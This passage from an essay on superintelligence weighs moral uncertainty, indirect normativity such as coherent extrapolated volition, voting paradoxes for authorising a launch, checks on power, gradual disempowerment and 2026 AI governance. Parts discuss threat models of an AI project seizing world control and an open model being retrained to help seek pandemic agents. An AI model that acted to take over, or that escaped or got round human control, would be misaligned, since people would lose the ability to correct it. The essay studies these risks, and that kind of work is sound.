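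The essay offers awkward support for the case for waiting. Someone who thinks the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed utopia, which is hardly cautious. Most people would take the utopia, and they wouldn't call a builder unsafe for delivering it.

The essay supports premise 2 better where it describes errors that are terrible by ordinary standards. If digital minds can suffer and their owners treat them as software, the result could be cruelty on an unprecedented scale. But if society gives them full rights, including votes, they could multiply until they outnumber humans and control how everyone lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is often no safe option that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. A builder who is modest about philosophy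 still has to choose how to treat digital minds.

### The best opinion of 1800

Past moral error gives a rough test of both arguments, if we imagine that someone in 1800 had an obedient superintelligence and conscientiously directed it according to the best respectable opinion of the day. William Wilberforce, the leading British campaigner against the slave trade, did not think enslaved people were ready for immediate freedom. No country then gave women the vote on the same terms as men, and Britain hanged men for having sex with other men until 1835. The superintelligence might have ended smallpox and famine within a few years, but also preserved slavery in some milder form forever.

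Better answers did exist in 1800. Mary Wollstonecraft had published her case for women's rights in 1792, and Jeremy Bentham had argued that the suffering of animals counts. Around 1785 Bentham also wrote an essay against punishing homosexuality, but it didn't appear in print until 1978. So part of the difficulty was that a builder had no accepted method for telling sound unorthodox arguments, like Bentham's, from bad ones. Timing would have mattered too, because France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Two French builders working a few years apart might have made opposite policies permanent.

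There is little reason to think that the present is the first age without such moral errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the suffering of tens of billions of farm animals every year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. People who reject that view can usually name something else that they think our age gets badly wrong.

But the case of 1800 also supports William_S. A builder who asked only for a cure for smallpox could have done a great deal of good without a moral theory. The damage comes from giving broad instructions and then making them permanent. Understanding values well enough might therefore mean knowing which decisions to leave open, which is much less than knowing the right answer to each. However, a builder with that much power might not have stopped at smallpox, and someone like Napoleon probably wouldn't have.

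One weakness of the test is that it treats today's opinions as correct. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He expects that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people now. If he is right, people's horror at an outcome today doesn't reliably show that a superintelligence should prevent it.

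### Telling the system to find out

The main reply to all this is that nobody needs the answers in advance, because a builder could tell the superintelligence to find them or to defer to people who might. Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity, in which the makers specify a process for arriving at values instead of writing the values into the system. The alternative is direct specification, for which *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) gives Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the classic example. One indirect instruction that Bostrom considers is to do whatever is morally right, on the grounds that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what that is. But the instruction does nothing useful if there are no moral facts, and any that exist might demand something that hardly anyone alive would accept.

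The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. It is based on people's volition, his word for what they would choose if they knew the facts. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition.

The proposal applies this idea to everyone. The system would model what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, or could think better. It would then take into account the kind of people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is no reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his volition doesn't include the murder. The system would also model how people's views would develop as they talked and lived together, since nobody forms values alone.

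Next it would look for agreement among these extrapolated wishes. A strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the system should leave their options open, and if the whole calculation is too chaotic, it should shut down safely. People's extrapolated wishes would also govern the method itself. Yudkowsky meant the process only as a starting point, to work out what humanity would want to replace it with.

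*Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) proposes a less ambitious system, one that takes seriously the chance that it is wrong, makes small changes and waits to see how they turn out, and seeks others' approval before acting. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, compares its attitude to that of a professor teaching Kant who can out-argue any student but still allows that a student might be right. He cites as precedents Edmund Burke, who distrusted sudden reform after the French Revolution, and the ancient Daoists, who preferred to let things be.

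If everyone with enough power does what they personally think best, one mistaken actor can impose a result that 99% of people oppose. The proposal addresses this problem. A humble superintelligence in 1800 would not have made slavery permanent, but it might not have ended it either, because the planters would have withheld their approval.

### What these schemes take for granted

Each of these schemes requires its designers to settle fewer moral questions than direct specification does, but they still have to settle some before they switch the system on.

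One question is whose wishes count. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend extrapolating the wishes of all living humans. They call this the obvious default for people who disagree to settle on, but don't claim it is ideal. Animals and future generations would count only as far as living humans care about them, or would care on reflection. In 1800 this rule would have included enslaved people, a large improvement on consulting only those with social standing. But it doesn't guarantee a kind result. Yudkowsky admits that if only 20% of people turned out to care about fairness, the other 80% might vote to exclude them. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights, because that would impose his own values on everyone.

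Yudkowsky argues for that restraint by imagining terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. Telling them to drop their religion would be useless, so the best advice is the general rule that they should not trust their present selves and should include the whole world. He concludes that he should follow the same advice. The argument works only on builders who already doubt themselves, who are probably not the ones to worry about most.

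How to extrapolate is just as contentious. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks in what order a reflecting mind should learn things. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may end up with different values from someone who does the reverse, because whatever comes first frames what comes later. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and he doesn't much mind as long as each is a good place to live. But judging that requires a prior idea of what a good place to live is. If that idea doesn't come from the extrapolation, it comes from the programmers, whose choices Yudkowsky grants could make a huge difference.

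Someone must also sign off on the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky considers giving this role to a "Last Judge", who could only approve the outcome or stop it. He would allow the programmers about three attempts, because anyone who tried sixteen versions until one looked right would be choosing the outcome themselves. Even a tolerant judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the year 2000, but a judge who ignores their own horror provides no protection against a process that has gone wrong. To do the job properly, the judge would have to know when moral shock is a warning and when it is only a reaction to the unfamiliar, and this is a large part of what nobody yet understands about values.

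Schwitzgebel's system needs less of this, since it takes small steps and people can object along the way. But its designers would have to decide whose approval it must seek and how to distinguish honest argument from manipulation. Jared Harris, a commenter, warned that the Daoist ideal could go wrong because a machine that regards people as a nature lover regards wild animals might treat them as something to manage. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree with the first version of Harris's worry. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai raises a different concern, that a system much better at philosophy than humans might find it hard to justify deferring to them.

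A system that won't act without wide approval will sometimes refuse its own builder, which also conflicts with the way the control question is usually put. If the builder can override the refusal, the approval requirement protects nobody from the builder. If it can't, the builder has given up power that few builders have shown any wish to give up. The indirect schemes make the value question easier partly by turning it into a question about who decides.

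### If there is nothing to discover

This may seem to assume that moral questions have right answers. Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people care about. On a simple version of their view, humanity has nothing left to learn about values. People want different things and need to strike a bargain.

Some bargains would be easy. Suppose one group wants Earth kept wild and doesn't care about other galaxies, while another wants as many happy people as possible and doesn't care where they live. If the first group gets Earth and the second gets everything else, both get nearly all they want. No such trade can satisfy both people who think nobody should ever create suffering minds and people who insist on being free to create them.

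Bargains also reflect the power of the people who make them. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. That was far better than no bargain, but someone who finds it unfair is appealing to a standard from outside the bargain. The same will be true of any deal made without the participation of animals, future people or digital minds. Anti-realists can hold such standards too, though they regard them as their own.

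People can also be wrong about what they themselves value. A student who is sure of wanting to be a doctor may train for ten years and then hate the job. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one anti-realist says that their true values are whatever they would reach by a process of reflection they endorse. Another commenter objects that a process can seem perfectly good and still miss something, as when someone spends a century looking for the prime factors of a huge number, finds only 2 and 7, and wrongly thinks the job is done. The anti-realist answers that a number has its factors whether or not anyone looks for them, but true values don't exist independently of the process, so it can't get them wrong. They admit, though, that they don't yet know which process they would endorse.

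So anti-realism changes premise 3 without removing it. Humanity would lack a fair agreement and a settled way of thinking rather than a set of facts. But anti-realism makes the premise easier to satisfy, because people can agree on terms without first finding out who is right.

### Whether it does harm to ask

Yudkowsky and Soares object to asking this question now because they fear that debating values makes superintelligence look like a prize. They advise world leaders to separate "should we rush to build this?" from "what should we do with it?" and to deal with the first question first. They say that whoever creates a superintelligence doesn't own it; the superintelligence simply "has a planet". They also fear that debates about values, even about their own favourite proposal, could wreck an agreement that people of every moral outlook have reason to sign. Yudkowsky held a similar view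 in 2004. To discourage speculation about what extrapolated humanity would choose, he made members of his mailing list donate $10 for the right to argue about it for 48 hours.

Governments that disagree about religion and human rights can still agree that they want to survive. But the danger that discussing what to do with a superintelligence will make it look like a prize depends on which answer people discuss. If the answer is that the winner decides, every government has a reason to race. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the wishes of all living people instead, partly so that people would have nothing to fight over. This gives governments less reason to race, since the outcome is supposed to be much the same whoever builds the system. Saying that nobody knows what to do with a superintelligence doesn't make it sound like much of a prize either.

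The objection also assumes that work on values can wait until control is solved. Suppose, for illustration, that solving control takes ten years and understanding values well enough takes thirty. If people work on both from now, there will be twenty years in which someone could control a superintelligence without knowing what goals to give it. If they start on values only after solving control, that period will last thirty years.

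## What it would mean to understand governance well enough

Every scheme for settling values leaves somebody with power. Yudkowsky's proposal has programmers and a Last Judge, and Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence needs people whose approval counts. Someone has to choose these people, and someone has to be able to remove them if they turn out badly. A government or company with excellent values at launch might still be unsafe, because it could have different leaders in twenty years, and perhaps nobody would be able to stop them.

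### Five open problems

Understanding governance well enough would mean having workable answers to at least five questions:

1. Who may authorise a launch that puts everyone at risk?
2. What can check the people who direct a system stronger than every court, army and market together?
3. How does that power pass from one holder to the next?
4. How do people notice mistakes and reverse them?
5. What standing do future people and digital minds have?

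Humanity already knows something about all of these. Scholars have studied voting for centuries, many constitutions have restrained rulers, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Bostrom and colleagues drew up twelve requirements that a good policy on superintelligence should meet. They left it to others to design such policies, which may be hard because some of the requirements conflict. For example, governments should be able to change constitutions quickly and enforce decisions worldwide, but power should not become more concentrated than necessary. As an alternative to such fast worldwide decisions, they mention slowing the technology down until ordinary decision-making can keep up.

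### Who may authorise a launch

Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk if somebody launched a superintelligence, so they conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. But compensating her would not mean she had agreed to the risk. A factory can reasonably pay its neighbours for noise, but most people would object if it took a 5% chance of killing them without asking, even if it paid them. Compensation would also be impossible if the launch killed everyone.

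Asking everyone for permission would not work either, because among eight billion people somebody will always refuse. The alternative is some kind of vote, and social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, explains why even a fair vote can go wrong. Suppose the world splits into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
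| A | Launch now | Wait ten years | Never launch |
| B | Wait ten years | Never launch | Launch now |
| C | Never launch | Launch now | Wait ten years |

Suppose two thirds of voters prefer launching now to waiting, two thirds prefer waiting to never launching, and two thirds prefer never launching to launching now. Some voters whose first choice is never launching might still prefer launching now to waiting, because they think a delay would only give a worse builder time to catch up. Whatever the world chooses, two thirds of voters would prefer something else. A chairman who wants a launch can get one by first holding a vote between waiting and never launching, which waiting wins, and then a vote between waiting and launching now.

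The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning voters' rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
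- No single voter always gets their way.

Arrow's theorem is much narrower than the claim that democracy is impossible, which people sometimes take it to mean. Majority rule works well between two options. It also works with more options if they fit on a scale, such as from the earliest launch to the latest, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Group C breaks that pattern, and without such voters the cycle disappears. The theorem also covers only rankings. Voters could score each option instead, but then they could exaggerate, and nobody knows how to compare one person's seven out of ten with another's.

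A reasonable vote on launching a superintelligence is possible, but the choice of procedure may decide the result. Democracies cope with this because the losers can reopen most questions at the next election, which they might not be able to do after a launch.

Social choice theory also starts from a given list of voters. It doesn't show whether a majority of people now alive is entitled to risk everyone else's future. If 90% of the world voted to launch a superintelligence, the other 800 million people could still ask why they should have to share the risk.

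Even a unanimous vote might mean little if a superintelligence had already influenced the voters. Bostrom and his co-authors describe a "super-persuader" that could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, and suggest that a person's consent might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser of their own. That could work once many people have such advisers, but before the first launch nobody outside the project would have one as capable as the builder's.

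### Checking the people in charge

The usual remedy for excessive power is to divide it, so that one body makes the laws, another enforces them and a third judges disputes. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. Richardson resigned, and his deputy also refused. A third official obeyed, but the public was furious and Congress began to consider impeachment. The next summer the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over his secret tapes. The Court had no force of its own to make him obey, but he complied and resigned within weeks.

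The constitutional checks on Nixon worked because he needed lawyers to carry out his orders and politicians to keep him in office. A president with an obedient superintelligence would not have needed Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned rather than fire the Watergate special prosecutor.

The command of nuclear weapons looks like a closer precedent, since these weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people. American weapons have coded locks, and no single officer can launch a land-based missile alone. These precautions protect against a rogue crew but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Safety then depends on the judgement of the people who receive the order or a warning of attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm.

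Nuclear weapons also give their owners less power than one might expect. The United States was the only country with them from 1945 to 1949, but President Truman's party lost both houses of Congress in 1946. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could probably collect taxes or police a city.

A builder might instead put the checks into the machine, for example by making it obey an order only if five of nine keyholders approve it. If each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order, five or more will approve fewer than one in a thousand such orders. The chance is much higher if one party appoints all nine or can threaten them. Many countries address a similar problem in their highest courts by appointing judges at different times or through different bodies. But engineers who can rewrite the five-of-nine rule don't need any of the keys, so someone has to watch them.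 Nobody has tested such safeguards against people with a superintelligence to help them get round them.

### Succession and mistakes

When a president loses an election, soldiers and officials start taking orders from the winner. This depends on them agreeing about who won, which people forget because the change normally happens smoothly. After the American election of 1876, several states sent Congress rival sets of results, and the Constitution did not say who should choose between them. Congress created a fifteen-member commission, which awarded the presidency to Rutherford Hayes by eight votes to seven.

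A superintelligence built to obey "the lawful president" would have had two candidates to choose from. If it chose between them, a machine would have been picking the country's ruler. If it obeyed the sitting president until someone settled the dispute, he would have had a strong reason to keep the dispute going. If a company directed a superintelligence, company law would let its shareholders, or whoever bought their shares, choose who governed the world.

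Governments also need ways to discover and correct their mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. Journalists report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it expect to lose the next election. A government with a superintelligence could influence most of what people read, and its decisions might be too complicated for outsiders to judge without help from another AI system. Voters might also lose the power to remove politicians from office.

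Legislators already use sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless they renew it. Every grant of power over a superintelligence could likewise expire unless renewed. That seems a good default, but it works only if somebody can make the holder give the power back at the deadline.

### Future people and digital minds

Future people can't vote or sue, though they have more at stake than anyone. A few governments have appointed someone to speak for future generations. A 2015 law gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them. A veto would make such an office more useful but also dangerous, because future people could never complain about how the commissioner used it.

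Digital minds raise the opposite problem, because they could outvote humans by multiplying. If a mind and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. Bostrom and his co-authors see three options for society: deny equal votes to minds that are like people in every relevant way, limit the creation of new minds, or accept that anyone who can pay for copies can buy elections.

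They also mention a version of the first option in which whoever makes a copy splits their vote with it, so each family of minds keeps the same total. This would prevent the takeover, but a mind from a large family might have only a millionth of a vote, through no fault of its own. One person, one vote is about as settled as any principle in politics, and people would have to decide whether to give it up.

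### What known checks depend on

Most of these checks, including courts, elections, sunset clauses and officers' refusal to obey, work only while rulers need other people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has done more to make governments serve people than formal rights have. States needed educated workers and willing soldiers, so they built schools and extended the vote.

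Countries that depend on oil revenue show what can happen when rulers need their people less. A government that gets most of its money from oil instead of taxes can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it has less reason to listen to anyone else. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. An obedient superintelligence could make any country a more extreme case, because the country's rulers could do without workers and the army as well as taxpayers.

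### Losing influence without a coup

A would-be tyrant could exploit this, and a coup by the builder is the most obvious danger. But Kulveit and his co-authors are mainly concerned with a future in which nobody seizes power. They begin with the economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of America's GDP and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Farmers grow coffee for people who have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't. As wages disappear, most people will lose their influence over what the economy produces.

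Governments would then raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Competition with other countries would push them to automate their armies and offices. Citizens could still vote, but ministers would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws. A country might look well run, with less crime and better public services, while its people gradually lost the ability to change its direction.

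Culture could drift in the same way. Harmful ideologies have always been limited because communities that ruined themselves stopped passing on their beliefs. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a belief could keep spreading even if it was disastrous for the people who held it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, it would solve one problem by making another worse. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system would not be enough.

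### How convincing this is

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that everyone would lose power. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people would still own the machines. If human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, and governments could tax AI systems' own income. If the leaders of the biggest countries and companies were about to lose control, they could find out by asking truthful AI advisers, and there are few enough of these leaders that they could probably agree to stop. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power after engineers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

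One possible reply is that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how ministers spend the money. The example is less helpful than it looks, because English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradual change. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove James II from the throne.

Davidson seems right that the strongest version of the theory is unproven. But he accepts that most people could lose their influence to a small group of owners, executives and officials, even if nobody in that group planned it. This weaker version is bad enough to support the governance premise, because most citizens would take little comfort in knowing that some humans were still in charge.

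He also thinks people could deal with a gradual problem as it appeared, with better information than they have now and help from AI systems. This is a good reason not to design every remedy in advance, but people's bargaining power would shrink as the problem grew. A general strike can paralyse a country today because so much of the economy needs workers. If workers did only a twentieth of what they do now, the government could probably ignore them.

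Davidson's other objection is that handing decisions to AI systems might be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned systems could govern better. That may be true, but people would still need a way to tell if the systems stopped governing better than humans, and a way to take the decisions back.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could slow them down. People who fear losing their jobs or rights organise, and what they expect can matter as much as what is happening. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and the expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause upheaval before anyone builds it.

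Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that society would slide quietly into powerlessness. But his alternative isn't especially reassuring, because it includes serious social conflict at about the time governments would need to agree on new rules.

### Governance in autumn 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They asked for mandatory tests before companies release their most advanced models, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI systems crossed certain thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch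 government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Acting on the call would be a real advance, but its signatories have not said who should be allowed to launch a superintelligence or who could remove the people directing it. The institution they want to explore would bring states together but would be far from having the power to overrule one.

The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice. A day later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council and, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), called for international cooperation and common testing standards. Two of the leading builders were asking for the kind of international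 arrangements that their president had just dismissed.

America and China took smaller steps after a summit in Washington that month, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Even their names for the subject differed. The White House called it "Super Intelligence", Trump's new term for AI in general, while Beijing kept "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

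In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Keeping a human in the decision would preserve the chance that someone catches a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but only if that person has time to think and is free to refuse.

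The US government has more power over AI builders than its formal rules suggest. An executive order of June 2026 proposed a voluntary framework under which companies would give officials early access to their top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The withdrawal shows that a determined government can stop a company quickly. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are applying it fairly.

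Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about who may limit the use of a powerful system. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare label according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

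Both sides had a point. Nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on the armed forces, and the appeals court's majority accepted that a company's continuing influence over its models could be a security risk. But checks exist to restrain the kind of government that rejects outside limits on its use of AI. The courts at least heard the case, and one ruled against the government, which is some evidence that the old checks still work on today's AI systems.

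The European Union has the clearest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers work on companies that want European customers, but a builder would have much less reason to care about losing those customers if a superintelligence could supply whatever its builder needed.

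All this is good evidence that humanity has no agreed answer to the governance question, but weaker evidence that nobody could find one. Trump rejected international oversight because he didn't want it, and a discovery in political science might not have changed his mind. Institutions also take time to build. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that people have already learned to govern. It is right that this can be done, but in both cases people learned partly from disasters that civilisation survived.

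### Whether governance can ever mature

Critics of waiting can object that governance is a practice, more like parenting than chemistry, and will never be a mature science. Every generation makes new mistakes in governing, so on this view humanity would wait forever if it had to master governance first.

The objection is right about governance as a whole, but particular problems within it do get solved. Landlords and employers used to watch how people voted and punish those who voted against their wishes. Australian colonies introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, Britain followed in 1872, and open intimidation at the polls became much harder. The secret ballot dealt with this serious abuse well enough that few people would now go back to open voting. Someone who wants to wait can hope for similar progress on the five problems here without expecting a complete theory of government.

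If people learn to govern mainly by practising, they need something safe to practise on. A city could let an AI system award housing benefits under a five-of-nine rule, and pay outsiders to try to bribe the keyholders or tamper with the software. The worst result would be some unfair decisions that a court could reverse. Such trials would reveal many ordinary weaknesses, but much less about whether the same rule could restrain people with a superintelligence. Perhaps no safe experiment could ever settle that.

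Some of the five problems may therefore have no good solution. If so, the critics are right that the wait for one would never end. But that would defeat premise 5 without making a launch any safer. People would have to choose between never building a superintelligence and building one that nobody could reliably hold to account.

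## Whether it matters who the builder is

Most people who hear how much power a superintelligence could give its owner want to know who the owner would be. They would dread one owned by a dictator and worry less about one owned by a decent democracy. Premise 4, that no builder has what humanity lacks, can seem to contradict the obvious point that it matters who the owner is. Whether it does depends on how strongly we read the premise.

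### Two versions of the claim

Any builder that creates a superintelligence now has some chance of causing an outcome that is very bad and hard to undo. Strict builder-independence is the claim that this chance is the same whoever builds. Threshold builder-independence is the weaker claim that the chance differs between builders but is unacceptably high for all of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 70% if a lone individual builds superintelligence, 40% for a company, 35% for a government and 20% for a consortium of states, and that the acceptable level is 1%. Strict builder-independence is then false, because the individual's risk is three and a half times the consortium's, but threshold builder-independence is true, because even the consortium's risk is twenty times the acceptable level.

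In this example, the builder's identity affects how the options rank but not whether any of them should be permitted. An official who could refuse all four should do so. But if the official can only choose which one goes ahead, choosing the consortium over the company halves the risk. People who say it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence are often thinking about permission, while their critics are thinking about ranking, so both can be right.

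The threshold claim also depends on where the threshold is and which builders count. Someone who would accept a 25% risk, perhaps because they think the world is in great danger without a superintelligence, should let the consortium go ahead. Premise 4 concerns builders that exist or could exist soon, so a flawless builder that nobody could assemble doesn't refute it, but one builder in that group with a risk below 1% would. To establish the premise, its defenders therefore need reasons that apply to every such builder, not just a list of the faults of today's companies and governments. They have offered four.

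### Nobody can steer it

Yudkowsky and Soares give the simplest reason in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, another page of their online supplement. They argue that modern methods do not produce AI systems that do what their operators intend, so the operators' intentions can't affect the result. As they put it, "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who neglected their safety manuals but at least had them, and whose reactor was understood by physicists. Nobody understands the insides of an AI system well enough to write such a manual.

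If they are right, the risk is nearly the same whoever builds superintelligence. For example, if careful engineers have a 4% chance of keeping control and sloppy ones have a 1% chance, the risk of losing control is at least 96% either way.

The argument holds only if every builder's chance of keeping control is close to zero. If a careful builder had a 60% chance and a careless one a 20% chance, it would matter a lot who was building, even to someone who cared only about control. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is close to zero, but many researchers disagree. Companies have had some success in training today's systems to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The dispute is over whether their methods would still work on a system far cleverer than the people training it.

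### Nobody knows where to steer it

Even a builder that could steer a superintelligence would not know what it ought to be for. All builders share this ignorance, but that isn't a reason to treat them alike, because equally ignorant people can behave very differently. If two doctors can't work out what is wrong with a patient, the patient is much safer with the one who orders more tests and prescribes a mild painkiller than with the one who operates at once.

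*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the think tank Forethought, argues that democratic countries are more likely than authoritarian ones to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade. A companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), offers a rough calculation, based on the number of people represented, in which moving from autocracy to democracy matters far more than extending democracy to the whole world. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters increases that number a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold.

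Population is a crude measure of moral variety, since a hundred million people raised in one tradition can share the same blind spot. As the note acknowledges, neither a group of democracies nor a world democracy would represent future people, animals or digital minds, who may be most of those affected. Still, a lone ruler's moral mistakes are the least likely to meet resistance. General ignorance about values gives some support to threshold builder-independence but counts against the strict version.

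### Nobody could hold the builder to account

The third reason is that, after the launch, the known checks on power might no longer bind whoever directs the system. Forethought describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions its systems follow, and the obvious answer is to give its governing board the final say. If those systems then improve themselves fast enough, the board could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The project would then be a world government, and it alone would decide whether to hand power back.

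How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs suppliers and other outsiders. Forethought doesn't claim to know any of these. If progress were slow, or rivals caught up quickly, the board would remain one power among many.

Good laws at the start might not help, since a government with automated forces would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse its orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it affected policy. An elected government could use these methods as easily as a dictator.

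But builders start with different checks on their power. A company operates under a government that has soldiers, can monitor the company and can take control of it if it becomes alarmingly powerful. Forethought therefore thinks a company is the least likely builder to end up ruling the world. It also thinks a company would be a bad ruler, because company law was never meant for political power and the largest shareholders represent a small fraction of society. So whether a company is a safer builder than a government depends partly on how alert the company's government is. The lack of later checks supports the threshold claim only if a superintelligence would wipe out the government's advantages, which depends on the speed of progress.

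### What it discovers would spread

The physicist Michael Nielsen is more interested in what a superintelligence would discover than in who controls it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks science will probably find such recipes eventually and that a superintelligence would find them much sooner.

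Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that the dangers of scientific knowledge can't be separated from its benefits. His example is research on viruses. Gene therapists use altered viruses to carry treatments into cells, so they need to know how a virus spreads through the body and avoids the immune system. Somebody trying to start a pandemic would need the same knowledge. Quantum mechanics likewise led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

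A builder that trains its own system to refuse dangerous requests still can't train everyone else's. Nielsen reports that a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen compares making one powerful AI system safe to making matches that can't start a dangerous fire. People deal with fire by changing the surroundings instead, with building codes, alarms and fire brigades. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures.

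The history of the atomic bomb illustrates why a well-meaning builder might make little difference. Many of the scientists who worked on the bomb joined because they feared Hitler would get one first. Four years after Hiroshima, Stalin had one, partly thanks to spies inside the American project.

One weak point in Nielsen's argument is that nobody knows whether recipes for ruin exist. He admits that he has no proof, and that people's intuitions tend to follow their training, with physicists and chemists more willing than economists to believe such recipes exist. He does show that experts can badly underestimate nature. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. But even that bomb was far beyond the means of a small group, and atomic weapons still require material that governments guard closely.

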